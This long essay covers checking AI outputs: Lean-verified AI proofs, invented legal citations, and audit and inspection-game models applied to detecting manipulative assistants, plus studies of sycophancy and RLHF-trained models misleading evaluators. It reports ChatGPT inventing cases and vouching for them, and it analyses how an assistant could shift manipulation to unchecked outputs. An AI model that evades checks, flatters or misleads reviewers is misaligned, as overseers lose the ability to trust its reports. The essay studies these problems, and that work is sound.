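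Axioms need the same sort of inspection. On 29 November, the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended Alpöge's method to a broader class of functions. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that an independent check confirmed that the code compiled, but that the code relied on three outside results as axioms, which Axiom Math had openly declared. Somebody still had to confirm that these axioms matched the cited theorems exactly, because a small difference could invalidate the extension. On 1 December, the extension was still not fully confirmed.

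Until recently, few people could use formal verification this way, because translating a proof into Lean took so much work. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how software engineers with a few spare hours at the weekend volunteered to help formalise the prime number theorem, proving one piece at a time. AI agents are much faster. According to Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, Axiom Math's agents turned the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages, into some 16 million lines of checked code.

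None of this helps much with an ordinary business document. A program could check that 56% is the right growth rate for two revenue figures, but it wouldn't detect that one of them covers 18 months unless someone had specified that both must cover the same length of time.

### A correct proof that nobody understands

Mathematicians used to save time by judging a manuscript by its writing. An author who couldn't explain an argument clearly had usually got it wrong, so readers could put aside most incoherent proofs of famous conjectures after a page or two. Tao has remarked that AI has broken this link between bad writing and bad mathematics.

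Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge admitted his code was "full of garbage", and IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* found that only one of the code's more than 175,000 files contained any comments. A reviewer who judged the proof by its style would have rejected it. A language model can also write a false proof in clear and confident prose, which would give a reader no reason to be suspicious.

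On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof. *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes two new versions, one of about 300,000 lines, meant to be easier to read, and one of about 76,000. Rubinstein and Sutherland ran checks on the short version too and found no errors. But the new versions had only been through machine checks, and no mathematician had read either in full.

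Rubinstein has written a 265-page draft explaining the argument for the zeta function, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The draft shows that the hypothesis follows from one main inequality and some supporting estimates, then reduces that inequality to 13 further claims, none of which it proves outright. Other people have produced explanations of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, also with a lot of help from AI. At the start of December, nobody had completed an independent human review of either explanation, but nobody had documented a fundamental error in the proof.

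The Lean proof doesn't depend on the explanations, so these gaps aren't a reason to doubt the hypothesis. Someone who needs the result for another theorem can already use it. But most mathematicians also want to know why it is true, and for that they will need a proof they can follow.

The prize depends on this kind of understanding too. The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules require a solution to appear in a suitable publication, survive at least two years of scrutiny and win general acceptance among mathematicians. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules dated from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) called the announcement historically significant but defended "the unhurried nature of the evaluation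 process". The institute has not yet decided whether to award the prize to Alpöge.

Many readers missed a false detail in Alpöge's note, which said he had produced more than 250,000 pages of written proof. Several news outlets repeated the figure. Three days after the announcement, he explained that it had been a joke. Dozens of people had tested the proof itself by then, but the page count didn't seem strange next to 17 million lines of code.

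### OpenAI's claims

OpenAI has made several claims that were almost as surprising, and outsiders have found them harder to confirm. In September 2026, it announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another Millennium Prize problem. The problem is whether the equations for the flow of liquids and gases can break down, for example by predicting that a fluid will reach infinite speed. OpenAI had stated its results fully in Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

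This case shows why the statement being proved matters. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* notes that OpenAI had solved a forced version of the problem, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The official description of the prize problem allows a smooth outside force in a proof that the equations break down, but a breakdown without any force would be a stronger result. Someone who read only that OpenAI had "solved Navier–Stokes" wouldn't know which of the two it had proved, and couldn't find out from the fact that a kernel had accepted the proof.

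There may also be a second mismatch, because a team led by Anders Hansen reported that OpenAI's Lean code did not correspond to its paper. If so, the successful check of the code covered a different argument from the one in the paper. It would give readers no reason to trust the paper's argument, which would need its own check. The mismatch wouldn't show that OpenAI's theorem was false.

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University have since claimed the stronger result, with no outside force, in a 79-page paper posted on the same day as the Riemann proof. Their proof depended on a numerical certificate that they had not made public when they posted the paper, so other mathematicians couldn't check the whole argument. Alpöge's success with the Riemann hypothesis makes this claim more believable, but checking the proof still requires the certificate.

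In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, or 719 by Mehta's count. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors. It has since retracted or amended some of the manuscripts. Counting these corrections would give only a minimum number of mistakes, because mathematicians probably haven't read all 722 with equal care. For now, readers should judge each manuscript by whether it has a Lean proof and whether anyone outside OpenAI has compared the formal theorem with the one in the text.

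OpenAI has withheld another proof, of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematics behind particle physics. Outsiders can't check it, so they can judge the claim only by OpenAI's record and by how likely a solution seemed beforehand. Maynard had much more evidence for judging the Riemann proof, because anyone could download the code.

### Invented court cases

All these proofs were surprising, which gave people a good reason to check them. Most invented legal citations don't surprise the reader. A citation lists the parties, the court, the year, and a volume and page number. Even an experienced lawyer has never heard of most real cases, so an invented one doesn't stand out.

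The best-known example is Mata v. Avianca. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, saying a metal serving cart had injured his knee during a flight. In March 2023, his lawyers filed a document that relied on several decisions ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions and told the court. When the judge, Kevin Castel, ordered Mata's lawyers to produce them, they filed excerpts that ChatGPT had also made up. In June, he fined two of the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

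One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had tried to check by asking ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered that it was. He needed an independent source, such as a legal database, because the system that had invented the case could repeat its error when asked about it.

The excerpts also looked much stranger than the citations. Castel called the legal analysis in one of them "gibberish". A judge who saw only the citation would have noticed nothing odd, so how ordinary the output looked depended on how much of it someone read.

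Looking up a case takes a few minutes, about as long as con-leche took to check the Riemann proof. Mata's lawyers skipped this step because they saw no reason to doubt the citations, not because it would have taken too long. A rule to check only surprising outputs wouldn't have helped them.

Random checks might have caught some of the invented cases, but a lawyer has little need to sample or otherwise choose which citations to check. If a filing has 30 citations and each takes two minutes to look up, checking them all takes an hour, which is little time to spend to avoid a fine or a lost case.

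A quick database search settles whether a cited case exists, but someone still has to read the decision to check that it supports the argument. Similarly, Lean can settle whether a formal proof is valid, but a person still has to check that the statement it proves matches the intended claim.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains a public database of court decisions about filings that contained AI-generated falsehoods, mostly invented citations. By the end of 2025, it listed more than 500 decisions from around the world. Many came after Mata v. Avianca made headlines, so publicity alone hasn't been enough to make lawyers check.

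### Famous cases and error rates

People remember the Riemann proof because it was correct, and they know about the false citations in Mata because somebody caught them. These cases therefore don't show that surprising AI outputs are usually right or that ordinary-looking ones are usually wrong.

Charlotin's database can't provide an error rate because it contains only cases that a court noticed and wrote about. 500 decisions would mean about 1,000 filings with invented citations if courts caught half of them, and about 10,000 if they caught one in 20. The database doesn't show what share courts caught, or how many filings lawyers wrote with AI and got right.

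The proofs have the opposite bias. At least one attempt at the Riemann hypothesis failed before Claude succeeded, and most failed attempts by AI systems probably never become public. Lean also rejects many wrong proofs before anyone announces them. The share of announced Lean proofs that are correct could therefore be very high even if almost every proof a model first produces is wrong.

An older example comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that commentators wondered whether it was a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated that a human would play it one time in 10,000, which is a surprisal of about 13 bits. The move turned out to be excellent, and AlphaGo won the game.

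Move 37 has become a standard example of a machine finding something that people had missed. But AlphaGo also played some strange moves in the fourth game, after a brilliant move by Lee, and those were mistakes in a game it went on to lose. Someone who had learned from move 37 to trust AlphaGo's odd moves would have been wrong two games later.

To find out how often surprising outputs are wrong, somebody would have to check a random sample of them, and do the same for ordinary-looking outputs. OpenAI's manuscripts would be a good place to start. If mathematicians checked 50 of the 722 at random and found mistakes in five (again an invented result), the best estimate would be that about 72 of the 722 were wrong, although the true number could reasonably be anywhere from about 25 to 155. That range is wide, but the estimate would apply to all the manuscripts, including those nobody has had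 reason to question.

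## What happens when the checked party knows the rule

A random sample of OpenAI's manuscripts would give a fair estimate of their error rate, because nobody put the mistakes where mathematicians were least likely to look. But someone who wants to mislead can choose where to do it. For example, employees who know that head office questions only expense claims above $500 can safely pad the smaller ones.

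A *manipulative output* misleads its reader to serve an aim the reader would reject. If a system's behaviour depends on which outputs people check, a rule that works well against careless mistakes may do nothing against manipulation. Economists have studied similar problems since the 1970s, mostly involving borrowers, taxpayers and people making insurance claims. In their models, one side knows something that the other can learn only by paying for a check, and both sides know when checks will happen.

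### Why lenders check bad news

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considered an agreement between two people, such as an investor and a business owner. Only the owner can see the profits, but a costly audit would reveal them exactly. Before the year begins, the two agree on how much the owner will pay at each level of profit and which levels call for an audit.

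Townsend showed that the owner must pay the same fixed sum whenever there is no audit. If the payment varied, the owner would always give whichever unaudited report cost the least. The owner can pay less than the fixed sum only after an audit, and under the best agreements audits happen only when profits are low. This resembles an ordinary loan, where the borrower makes a fixed repayment and lenders inspect the accounts only after a default. Insurance with a deductible is similar, because customers bear small losses and the insurer investigates only larger ones.

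The investor audits reports of low profits because a dishonest owner could save money by making one. Even if half of all businesses had a bad year, so that such a report surprised nobody, the investor would still need to audit it. A report of astonishingly high profits wouldn't need an audit, since an owner who invented it would gain nothing.

But auditing every low report is wasteful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the owner makes either $100 or $40. She owes $50 in a good year and $20 in a bad one, and loses everything if an audit shows that she lied. After a good year, she keeps $50 if she tells the truth. If she lies, she keeps $80 without an audit and nothing with one. So lying earns her more on average only if the chance of an audit is below 37.5%. The investor can audit three in eight of the bad-year reports and still keep the owner honest, and an owner who dislikes risk would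 stay honest at an even lower rate. Townsend proved that random audits can work better than guaranteed ones, and called this a "major criticism" of the non-random scheme in the rest of his paper.

### Random audits and rebates

Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, studied random audits in more detail. Their examples include a tax office, a manager whose subordinates hide some of their output, and the bandits in a Kurosawa film who demand tribute from a village. In each case, someone collects money from people without knowing how much they have. The collector announces how much people must pay at each level of reported wealth, how likely each report is to be audited, and what people will owe after an audit. Nobody can pay more than they own, so the collector can't rely on enormous fines.

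Border and Sobel looked for schemes that raise a given amount with as little auditing as possible. In these schemes, payments rise with reported wealth and the chance of an audit falls. In their example with three levels of wealth, the most profitable scheme audits 60% of the lowest reports, 20% of the middle ones and none of the highest. Low reports get the most audits because richer people are tempted to submit them, and the highest get none because no liar would choose them.

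The best schemes also give honest people a rebate after an audit. The collector charges more at the start and returns some or all of it to anyone whose audited report turns out to be true. Liars get no rebate whether or not they are audited, so lying becomes less attractive, while honest people pay the same on average as before.

A firm could give an AI vendor extra credit whenever a surprising result passes a check. Checks cause delay, which gives vendors a reason to avoid surprising results even when they are true, and the credit would partly offset that incentive.

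Border and Sobel assumed that people care only about how much they pay on average. *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (Mookherjee and Png, 1989) considers taxpayers who dislike risk and an authority that wants to redistribute income. It finds that, under very general conditions, the authority should still audit some reports at random and reward people who told the truth. When the authority rewards honesty and punishes lying, auditing a report with certainty deters lying more than necessary, so the authority can save money by auditing less often. The same analysis applies to insurance claims. Border and Sobel's proof that audits should become steadily rarer as reported income rises doesn't cover people who dislike risk, so it is less clear whether that pattern holds for them.

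Random audits remain useful when the number of audits is fixed. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) considers how to divide a resource among people who all want as much as possible when only some of their claims can be checked. The best scheme combines targeted random audits with changes to how much people receive.

### A game with two kinds of manipulation

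Inspection games are a simpler way to study the same problem. One player decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to inspect, and neither sees the other's choice first. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces them to the analysis of arms control and disarmament in the 1960s.

Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, give a general version. Write *g* for the gain from a violation that nobody detects, *f* for the penalty after detection, and *d* for the chance that an inspection detects a violation. If the inspector inspects with probability *q*, a violator keeps *g* with probability 1 − *dq* and pays *f* with probability *dq*. On average, the violator gains

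*g* − *dq*(*g* + *f*)

which falls to zero when

*q* = *g* / (*d*(*g* + *f*))

Above that rate, breaking the rule doesn't pay.

Suppose the investment firm's assistant could manipulate its readers in two ways. A conspicuous manipulation, such as a false report that revenue tripled, gains it 10 if undetected. An ordinary-looking one gains it 6. If either is detected, the assistant gains nothing and loses 20. These numbers are invented and measure whatever the system's behaviour is aimed at. Assume for now that a check always detects manipulation.

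If the firm checks every conspicuous output and nothing else, a conspicuous manipulation always loses 20 and an ordinary-looking one always gains 6. The assistant would choose the ordinary-looking form every time. The firm's checks would find no manipulation, and its managers might conclude there wasn't any.

To deter both forms, the firm has to check at least 33% (10/30) of the conspicuous outputs and at least 23% (6/26) of the ordinary-looking ones. The table shows how these rates change with the amount the checked party loses if caught. The last column applies them to the earlier batch of 20 surprising summaries and 980 ordinary-looking ones.

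| Cost of detection, besides the lost gain | Check rate for conspicuous outputs | Check rate for ordinary-looking outputs | Checks per 1,000 summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1,000 |
| 20 | 33.3% | 23.1% | about 233 |
| 200 | 4.8% | 2.9% | about 30 |

If the firm only discards the manipulative outputs it finds, it has to check everything, as in the first row, because an assistant that loses only the gain it would have made has no reason to stop trying. With a penalty of 200, the firm can deter the assistant by checking about 5% of the conspicuous outputs and 3% of the rest.

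Almost all the checks in the last column are of ordinary-looking summaries, because there are so many more of them. Surprise still matters, since conspicuous summaries need to be checked at a higher rate. The earlier argument for checking them was that they were more likely to be wrong, but here the reason is that the checked party would gain more from a successful lie in one. If it would gain more from a lie in an ordinary-looking summary, those summaries would need the higher rate.

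Shifting checks towards surprising outputs can even reduce how much manipulation the firm detects. Suppose it starts by checking a random 20% of all outputs, which is too little to deter either conspicuous or ordinary-looking manipulation. The assistant gains 4 on average from a conspicuous manipulation and 0.8 from an ordinary-looking one, so it chooses the conspicuous form, and the firm detects a fifth of its attempts. If the firm then checks all the conspicuous outputs and no others, the assistant switches to the ordinary-looking form and the firm detects nothing.

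In practice, nobody knows the gains exactly. If an ordinary-looking manipulation gained 8 instead of 6, a check rate of 23% would no longer deter it. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026) therefore sets the audit rate high enough that a lie loses by a fixed margin. With a margin of 2, the firm would check 8/26 (31%) of its ordinary-looking outputs, and a lie would lose on average even if the gain were 8.

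### Sticking to the rule

If the checks deter all manipulation, each one costs the firm $20 and finds nothing. The firm then has a good reason to cancel them, but manipulation becomes worthwhile again once it does.

If neither side can make a binding promise, they may settle into an equilibrium, where neither gains by changing what it does. If a check costs the firm $20 and accepting a wrong summary costs it $900, as before, the equilibrium occurs when 2.2% of the summaries are manipulative, leaving honest mistakes aside. A check then saves $20 on average, the same as it costs. With less manipulation the firm would stop checking, and with more it would check everything.

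Harsher penalties don't reduce the 2.2%. According to Kolokoltsov and colleagues, Tsebelis argued that in equilibrium a bigger penalty changes how often the authorities enforce the law, not how often people break it. Raising the penalty for being caught from 20 to 200 would let the firm check 3% of its ordinary-looking summaries instead of 23%, but manipulation would be just as common. In Kolokoltsov and colleagues' own model, a bigger fine does reduce violations, but only because the inspector keeps the money and so has more reason to inspect.

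An inspector who can make a binding promise does better than one who can't. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), the inspector announces the probability of an inspection in each period, then uses something like a roulette wheel to decide whether to inspect. The probabilities can be the same as without the promise, but the other side now obeys the rule for as long as inspections remain.

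That last condition matters when the number of inspections is fixed. Suppose an inspector has one inspection for three days. The other side wants to commit up to two violations worth 1 each, but it loses 1 if caught, and the game ends. By von Stengel's formula, the inspector should inspect on the first day with probability 1/4, the second with 1/4 and the third with 1/2. The third day gets the most weight because an early inspection leaves the remaining days unguarded. The other side waits for the inspection and then breaks the rule on each remaining day. It gets two violations if the inspection comes on the first day, one if it comes on the second and none if it comes on the third, for an average of 0.75, compared with 2 if there were no inspection.

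A reviewer with a weekly quota of checks could have the same problem if the assistant's behaviour can depend on whether the quota has run out. Deciding at random, separately for each output, whether to check it avoids this, because one check doesn't make the next less likely. The firm can safely announce the rate as long as nobody can predict which outputs it will check, and it has to announce the rate if it wants to deter anyone.

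Von Stengel's inspector also doesn't need to know how many violations have gone unnoticed, because the best inspection schedule doesn't depend on that number. This is convenient for reviewers, who rarely know what they missed. However, the result holds only if the penalty is proportional to what the violator would have gained.

A promise to check can be hard to keep because the checker may expect to gain nothing from checking. Border and Sobel's collector knows in advance that every audit will find an honest person and probably end in a rebate. Peasants might not believe that bandits would bother to audit them and then leave with nothing. Border and Sobel suggest that the bandits could swear by a vindictive god, or set up a bureaucracy whose officials have their own reasons to follow the rules. A firm could try the second approach by paying an outside reviewer for each random check, under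 a contract that its managers can't cancel after a few months without finding a problem.

### How soon random checks find something

Random checks can detect manipulation even when they are too rare to deter it. If the firm checks each output with probability *q*, the chance that it checks none of *n* bad outputs is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

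With a check rate of 2%, the firm has a 2% chance of finding any given bad output, an 18% chance of finding at least one of 10, and an 87% chance of finding at least one of 100. On average, it will miss 49 bad outputs before it finds one.

For company summaries, that may be soon enough. Once the firm finds one manipulative summary, it can go back over the assistant's earlier work and correct the other 49. That would be too late for outputs that could each cause irreversible harm, such as an instruction to transfer all of a client's money, so those need a check every time, however ordinary they look.

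The formula assumes that a check always detects a bad output. If checks detect only half of them, *q* is in effect 1%, and the chance of finding at least one of 100 bad outputs falls to 63%. If checks can't detect a particular kind of manipulation, the chance of finding it is zero at any checking rate.

### How the US tax authority chooses returns

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses both kinds of check. A computer scores each tax return by comparing it with norms for similar returns, and a high score makes an audit more likely. The IRS doesn't publish the formula. It also audits a random sample of returns under its National Research Program and uses the results to work out the norms. Townsend mentioned in 1979 that IRS audits were said to be partly random, and gave the timing of bank audits as another example.

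The scores direct most of the auditors' time to returns that are likely to be wrong, which random selection alone would do badly. But the scores' accuracy depends on the data used to produce them, and audits of high-scoring returns give no direct evidence about the others. Suppose, with invented figures, that the share of high-scoring returns with serious errors fell from 40% to 10% over a few years. Taxpayers might have become more honest, or the dishonest ones might have learned what an ordinary return looks like. The random sample can show which, because in the second case auditors would find as many errors in it as before, mostly in returns with low scores.

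A random sample may not be necessary. Di Porto and co-authors estimated tax evasion in Italy from non-random audits alone, by modelling how auditors and taxpayers respond to each other. They also used the model to estimate the loss when tax offices don't commit to an audit policy. But their estimate of evasion depends on the model being right, whereas an estimate from a random sample doesn't require a theory of how people cheat.

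Taxpayers respond to the threat of an audit, but not always as the simple game predicts. In 1995, Minnesota's revenue department wrote to 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers to say that it would closely examine their next returns. Joel Slemrod, Marsha Blumenthal and Charles Christian reported in 2001 that people on low and middle incomes then paid more tax on average than a comparison group. The increase was larger among those with more opportunity to evade, such as the self-employed. People on high incomes reported owing less tax than the comparison group. They may have expected to negotiate with an auditor who wouldn't find everything, and so treated the return as an opening bid.

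In 2011, Henrik Kleven and colleagues published a larger experiment with more than 40,000 taxpayers in Denmark. Letters threatening an audit raised the income that people reported themselves, but had no effect on income that employers and banks had already reported to the tax office. There was hardly any evasion on that income to begin with. This suggests that the investment firm could take revenue figures directly from company filings, which would be easier than deterrence and would give the assistant no opportunity to misstate them.

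### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A fine can deter taxpayers because they care about money. It is much less clear what an AI system would lose by being caught. A developer can retrain, restrict or withdraw a model, but this deters manipulation only if the model's behaviour depends on avoiding those outcomes. If a model has no aims beyond the current conversation, being withdrawn next month is no penalty, and only checking every output would deter it.

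The economics applies much better to the companies and people who run AI systems than to the models themselves. A vendor that tuned its assistant to favor the vendor's products could lose customers, contracts or a lawsuit, and its managers would know that. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* says that its audit rate works only with a credible commitment to audit, collectible fines and a reliable way to verify reports. A firm can often meet all three conditions when it audits a vendor, but may meet only the first when it audits a model.

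Economists are also studying cases without fines. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) considers someone who shares out resources without charging for them, can audit only afterwards, and can impose only limited punishments. At first this person doesn't know what the recipients want, and has to learn it while they respond strategically. This is closer to a firm's position with an AI system. According to the paper, earlier results on costly audits don't readily apply to this setting.

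Checks can shape a system's behaviour even if it doesn't calculate its chances of being caught. In Kolokoltsov and colleagues' evolutionary model, people copy others who are doing better rather than working out the best strategy, so violations spread when violators do better. Training could have a similar effect if it rewarded whatever got past the checks.

The calculations in the table also assumed perfect checks, but participants in the chat experiment described earlier uncovered only about one in five of the model's wrong answers through their own questions. If the firm's checks were that weak and the penalty for being caught were 20, the formula would require the firm to check 115% of its ordinary-looking outputs, so even checking all of them would not deter manipulation. If the penalty were 200, checking 15% would be enough. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), which derives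 audit policies for people who misreport strategically, leaves noisy or partial verification as an open problem.

The theory may also be too pessimistic. *Inspector Leadership*, a book chapter on inspection games, notes that people under inspection obey the rules in the vast majority of cases. If training has already made a model honest, deterrence adds nothing, but random checks would still provide evidence that the training worked.

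A developer may also be running thousands of copies of one model. The copies share the same faults, so finding a manipulative output from one is a good reason to withdraw them all. Punishing only that copy would not deter the rest if each copy's behaviour depended only on what happened to that copy.

This could make rare checks much more powerful. Suppose 100 copies each produce one ordinary-looking manipulation worth 6, the firm checks 2% of outputs at random, and the penalty for detection is 200. If the firm holds each copy responsible only for its own output, each manipulation gains about 1.9 on average, because 2% is below the 2.9% needed to deter it. Now suppose that finding any one manipulation cancels all 100 gains and brings a single penalty of 200, shared by all the copies. The firm has an 87% chance of finding at least one, so the copies together lose about 94 on average. A single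 manipulation by one copy would still produce an average gain. The larger threat works only if the copies' behaviour serves a shared aim, and if the developer would really withdraw a profitable model because of one bad summary.

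## What training experiments show about models learning to look ordinary

A model's errors can come to look ordinary even if the model has no information about who checks its work or when. Developers train models partly by making them more likely to repeat outputs that got a good rating. If reviewers approve nearly everything that looks ordinary and question most things that don't, training will make ordinary-looking outputs more common, including wrong ones.

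Suppose, with invented numbers, that the investment firm's reviewers check 80% of surprising summaries and 5% of ordinary-looking ones. A check catches 90% of wrong summaries and rejects 10% of correct ones. Reviewers accept everything they don't check.

| Summary | Chance that reviewers reject it | Chance that they accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and ordinary-looking | 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5% | 99.5% |
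| Wrong and ordinary-looking | 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5% | 95.5% |
| Correct and surprising | 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% | 92% |
| Wrong and surprising | 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% | 28% |

Reviewers accept a wrong summary that looks ordinary more often than a correct one that looks surprising. This matters most for companies where the truth is surprising. Suppose 1% of companies triple their revenue, and the assistant at first reports the tripling 90% of the time and a false but ordinary-looking figure 10% of the time. In each round of training, the developer keeps only the summaries that reviewers accepted and trains the assistant to imitate them. Each round multiplies the odds of the false figure by the ratio of the two acceptance rates, 0.955/0.92, or about 1.04. For these companies, the assistant gives the false figure half the time after 59 rounds and 82% of the time after 100.

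Meanwhile, the assistant gets better on the other companies. If it starts with wrong but ordinary-looking figures for 3% of them, 59 rounds of training reduce that to about 0.3%. Its overall error rate falls from 3.1% to 0.8%, so the firm's managers would probably call the training a success. They probably wouldn't notice that the assistant had become unreliable about the few companies their clients most want to hear about.

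The false figure is more likely to be accepted because surprising summaries are checked 16 times as often as ordinary-looking ones, while a check is only 9 times as likely to reject a wrong summary as a correct one. If the first ratio were below the second, a correct surprising summary would be more likely to be accepted than a wrong ordinary-looking one. The firm could do this by checking just over 9% of ordinary-looking summaries or by making its checks more accurate. If checks never rejected a correct summary, reviewers would accept every true report of a tripling. But they would still accept 95.5% of the ordinary-looking errors, so training would discourage those only weakly.

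The studies of sycophancy, convincing errors and typical text described below show what happens when training rewards people's approval. That is only part of the mechanism in the example, and none of the studies tests checking triggered by surprise.

### Agreement with the user

Most of the evidence concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In its usual form, people compare pairs of responses and pick the better one in each. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices, then trains the main model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

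A response that agrees with a user's beliefs looks ordinary to that user, so sycophancy is fairly similar to the problem in the example. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues asked whether human preferences encourage it. They used 23 features to describe pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data, then used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected people's choices. Other things being equal, people somewhat preferred responses that matched the user's beliefs, and they also preferred truthful responses.

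A preference for agreeable answers could be harmless if the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones, using an automated grader to judge how agreeable a response was and whether the user's claim was valid. The grader matched human judgements on about 92% of the examples tested.

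They applied it to three collections of human choices. In Anthropic's collection, the preferred response was more agreeable than the rejected one 35.5% of the time, less agreeable 24.9% of the time, and equally agreeable the rest of the time. Excluding ties, people preferred the more agreeable response about 59% of the time. The figure was also about 59% for Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on models' answers, but only about 52% for Community Alignment, which collected choices from people in five countries.

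Much, but not all, of this preference was for agreeing with valid claims. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims on Chatbot Arena, people preferred the more agreeable response 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was 3.4 points in Anthropic's data and slightly negative in Community Alignment. High stakes didn't reliably make people more careful. As the stakes rose from low to high, the overall gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points on Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 points in Anthropic's data.

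Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally prefer agreement. That seems right. The pressure to flatter exists, but it depends on who is judging, what they are judging and their instructions.

### How training strengthens a small preference

Even a modest preference can have a large effect if training pushes hard enough. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a formula for the effect. Write *p* for the share of responses that have some trait before training, and β for how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Let *m*₁ be the average of e^(β × reward) over responses with the trait, *m*₀ the same average over the others, and *Z* the average over all responses. Under an idealised form of training, the share of responses with the trait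 changes by

*p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *Z*

For the companies whose revenue tripled, the trait is giving the false, ordinary-looking figure, so *p* is 0.1. If a summary's reward equals its chance of acceptance, the reward is 0.955 for the false figure and 0.92 for the true one. With β set to 10, the formula gives a rise from 10% to 13.6% in the share of summaries with the false figure. Stronger training would raise that share further.

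Training of this kind amplifies habits that a model already has. If the assistant never gave a false figure for those companies, *p* in the formula would be zero and training would have nothing to strengthen.

Shapira and colleagues then tested whether publicly available reward models give higher scores to responses that agree with a user's false beliefs. To each factual question they added a user's mistaken view, such as an incorrect guess at the answer. They then generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with the reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the endorsements scored higher on average.

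The reward therefore favoured correction on most questions. To test whether the scores predicted behaviour, the researchers had a model produce several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the rest. This is good evidence that the same training method can reduce one error and increase another, as in the example of the company summaries.

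The reason people prefer agreement is less clear. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a person judging answers may share the user's misconception. They conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers, but they haven't tested this. If they are right, the firm should avoid rewarding an assistant based on the verdict of the same reviewer whose forecast determines what counts as surprising.

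Replacing human judges with a model doesn't necessarily remove the pressure. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched 3,602 values, such as empathy and social harmony, for 20 that were likely to make an automated judge favour sycophantic answers. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using grading instructions that emphasised selected values, and compared it with versions trained on instructions that suppressed them. After 1,000 training steps, emphasising the values raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points. Values chosen at random, rather than for this effect, moved sycophancy in both directions. Telling a grader to reward "plausible" summaries might create a similar pressure towards ordinary-looking ones, though this is a guess.

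A model can also adjust to its reader without further training. In tests of 14 models, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points when the researchers placed a matching profile of the user just before the question. If the firm gave its assistant a profile of each reviewer, the assistant might write summaries closer to what that reviewer already believed.

### Wrong answers that pass a check

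Training can also make errors harder to spot even when someone looks for them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models with a standard form of RLHF and tested them on QuALITY, a set of hard reading questions, and APPS, a set of programming problems. People had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether an output was correct, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the known answers.

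The training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The false positive rate, meaning the share of wrong outputs that people judged correct, increased by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems. Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone. A technique that can detect deliberately planted deception from a model's internal activity did not work on these unplanned errors.

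The result shows that training can help errors get through checks. It can't show that models learn to avoid checks, because these people judged every output they were given. Both effects would matter for the firm. If training lowered the catch rate from 90% to 70%, reviewers would accept 96.5% of the wrong ordinary-looking summaries instead of 95.5%, and 44% of the wrong surprising ones instead of 28%. Most of the harm would be among the summaries the firm checks most, and checking even more of them would only partly help.

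The time limit makes the experiment realistic for a busy office but less informative about reviewers who can spend an afternoon on a problem or phone the company. The models are also at least two years old. Newer models may make fewer mistakes for training to disguise, or their mistakes may be more convincing.

### Raters' preference for typical text

People who judge AI outputs also seem to favour text that reads the way text usually does, a tendency known as typicality bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Zhang and colleagues that people tend to prefer responses to which a base model assigns higher probability, and therefore lower surprisal, even when the responses are equally correct. A base model has been trained to predict text but not yet to please people.

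This finding is the closest to the example because it concerns how expected an answer is rather than whether it agrees with someone. A more accurate reward model wouldn't fix the bias. If people's choices contain it, a reward model that predicted those choices perfectly would contain it too.

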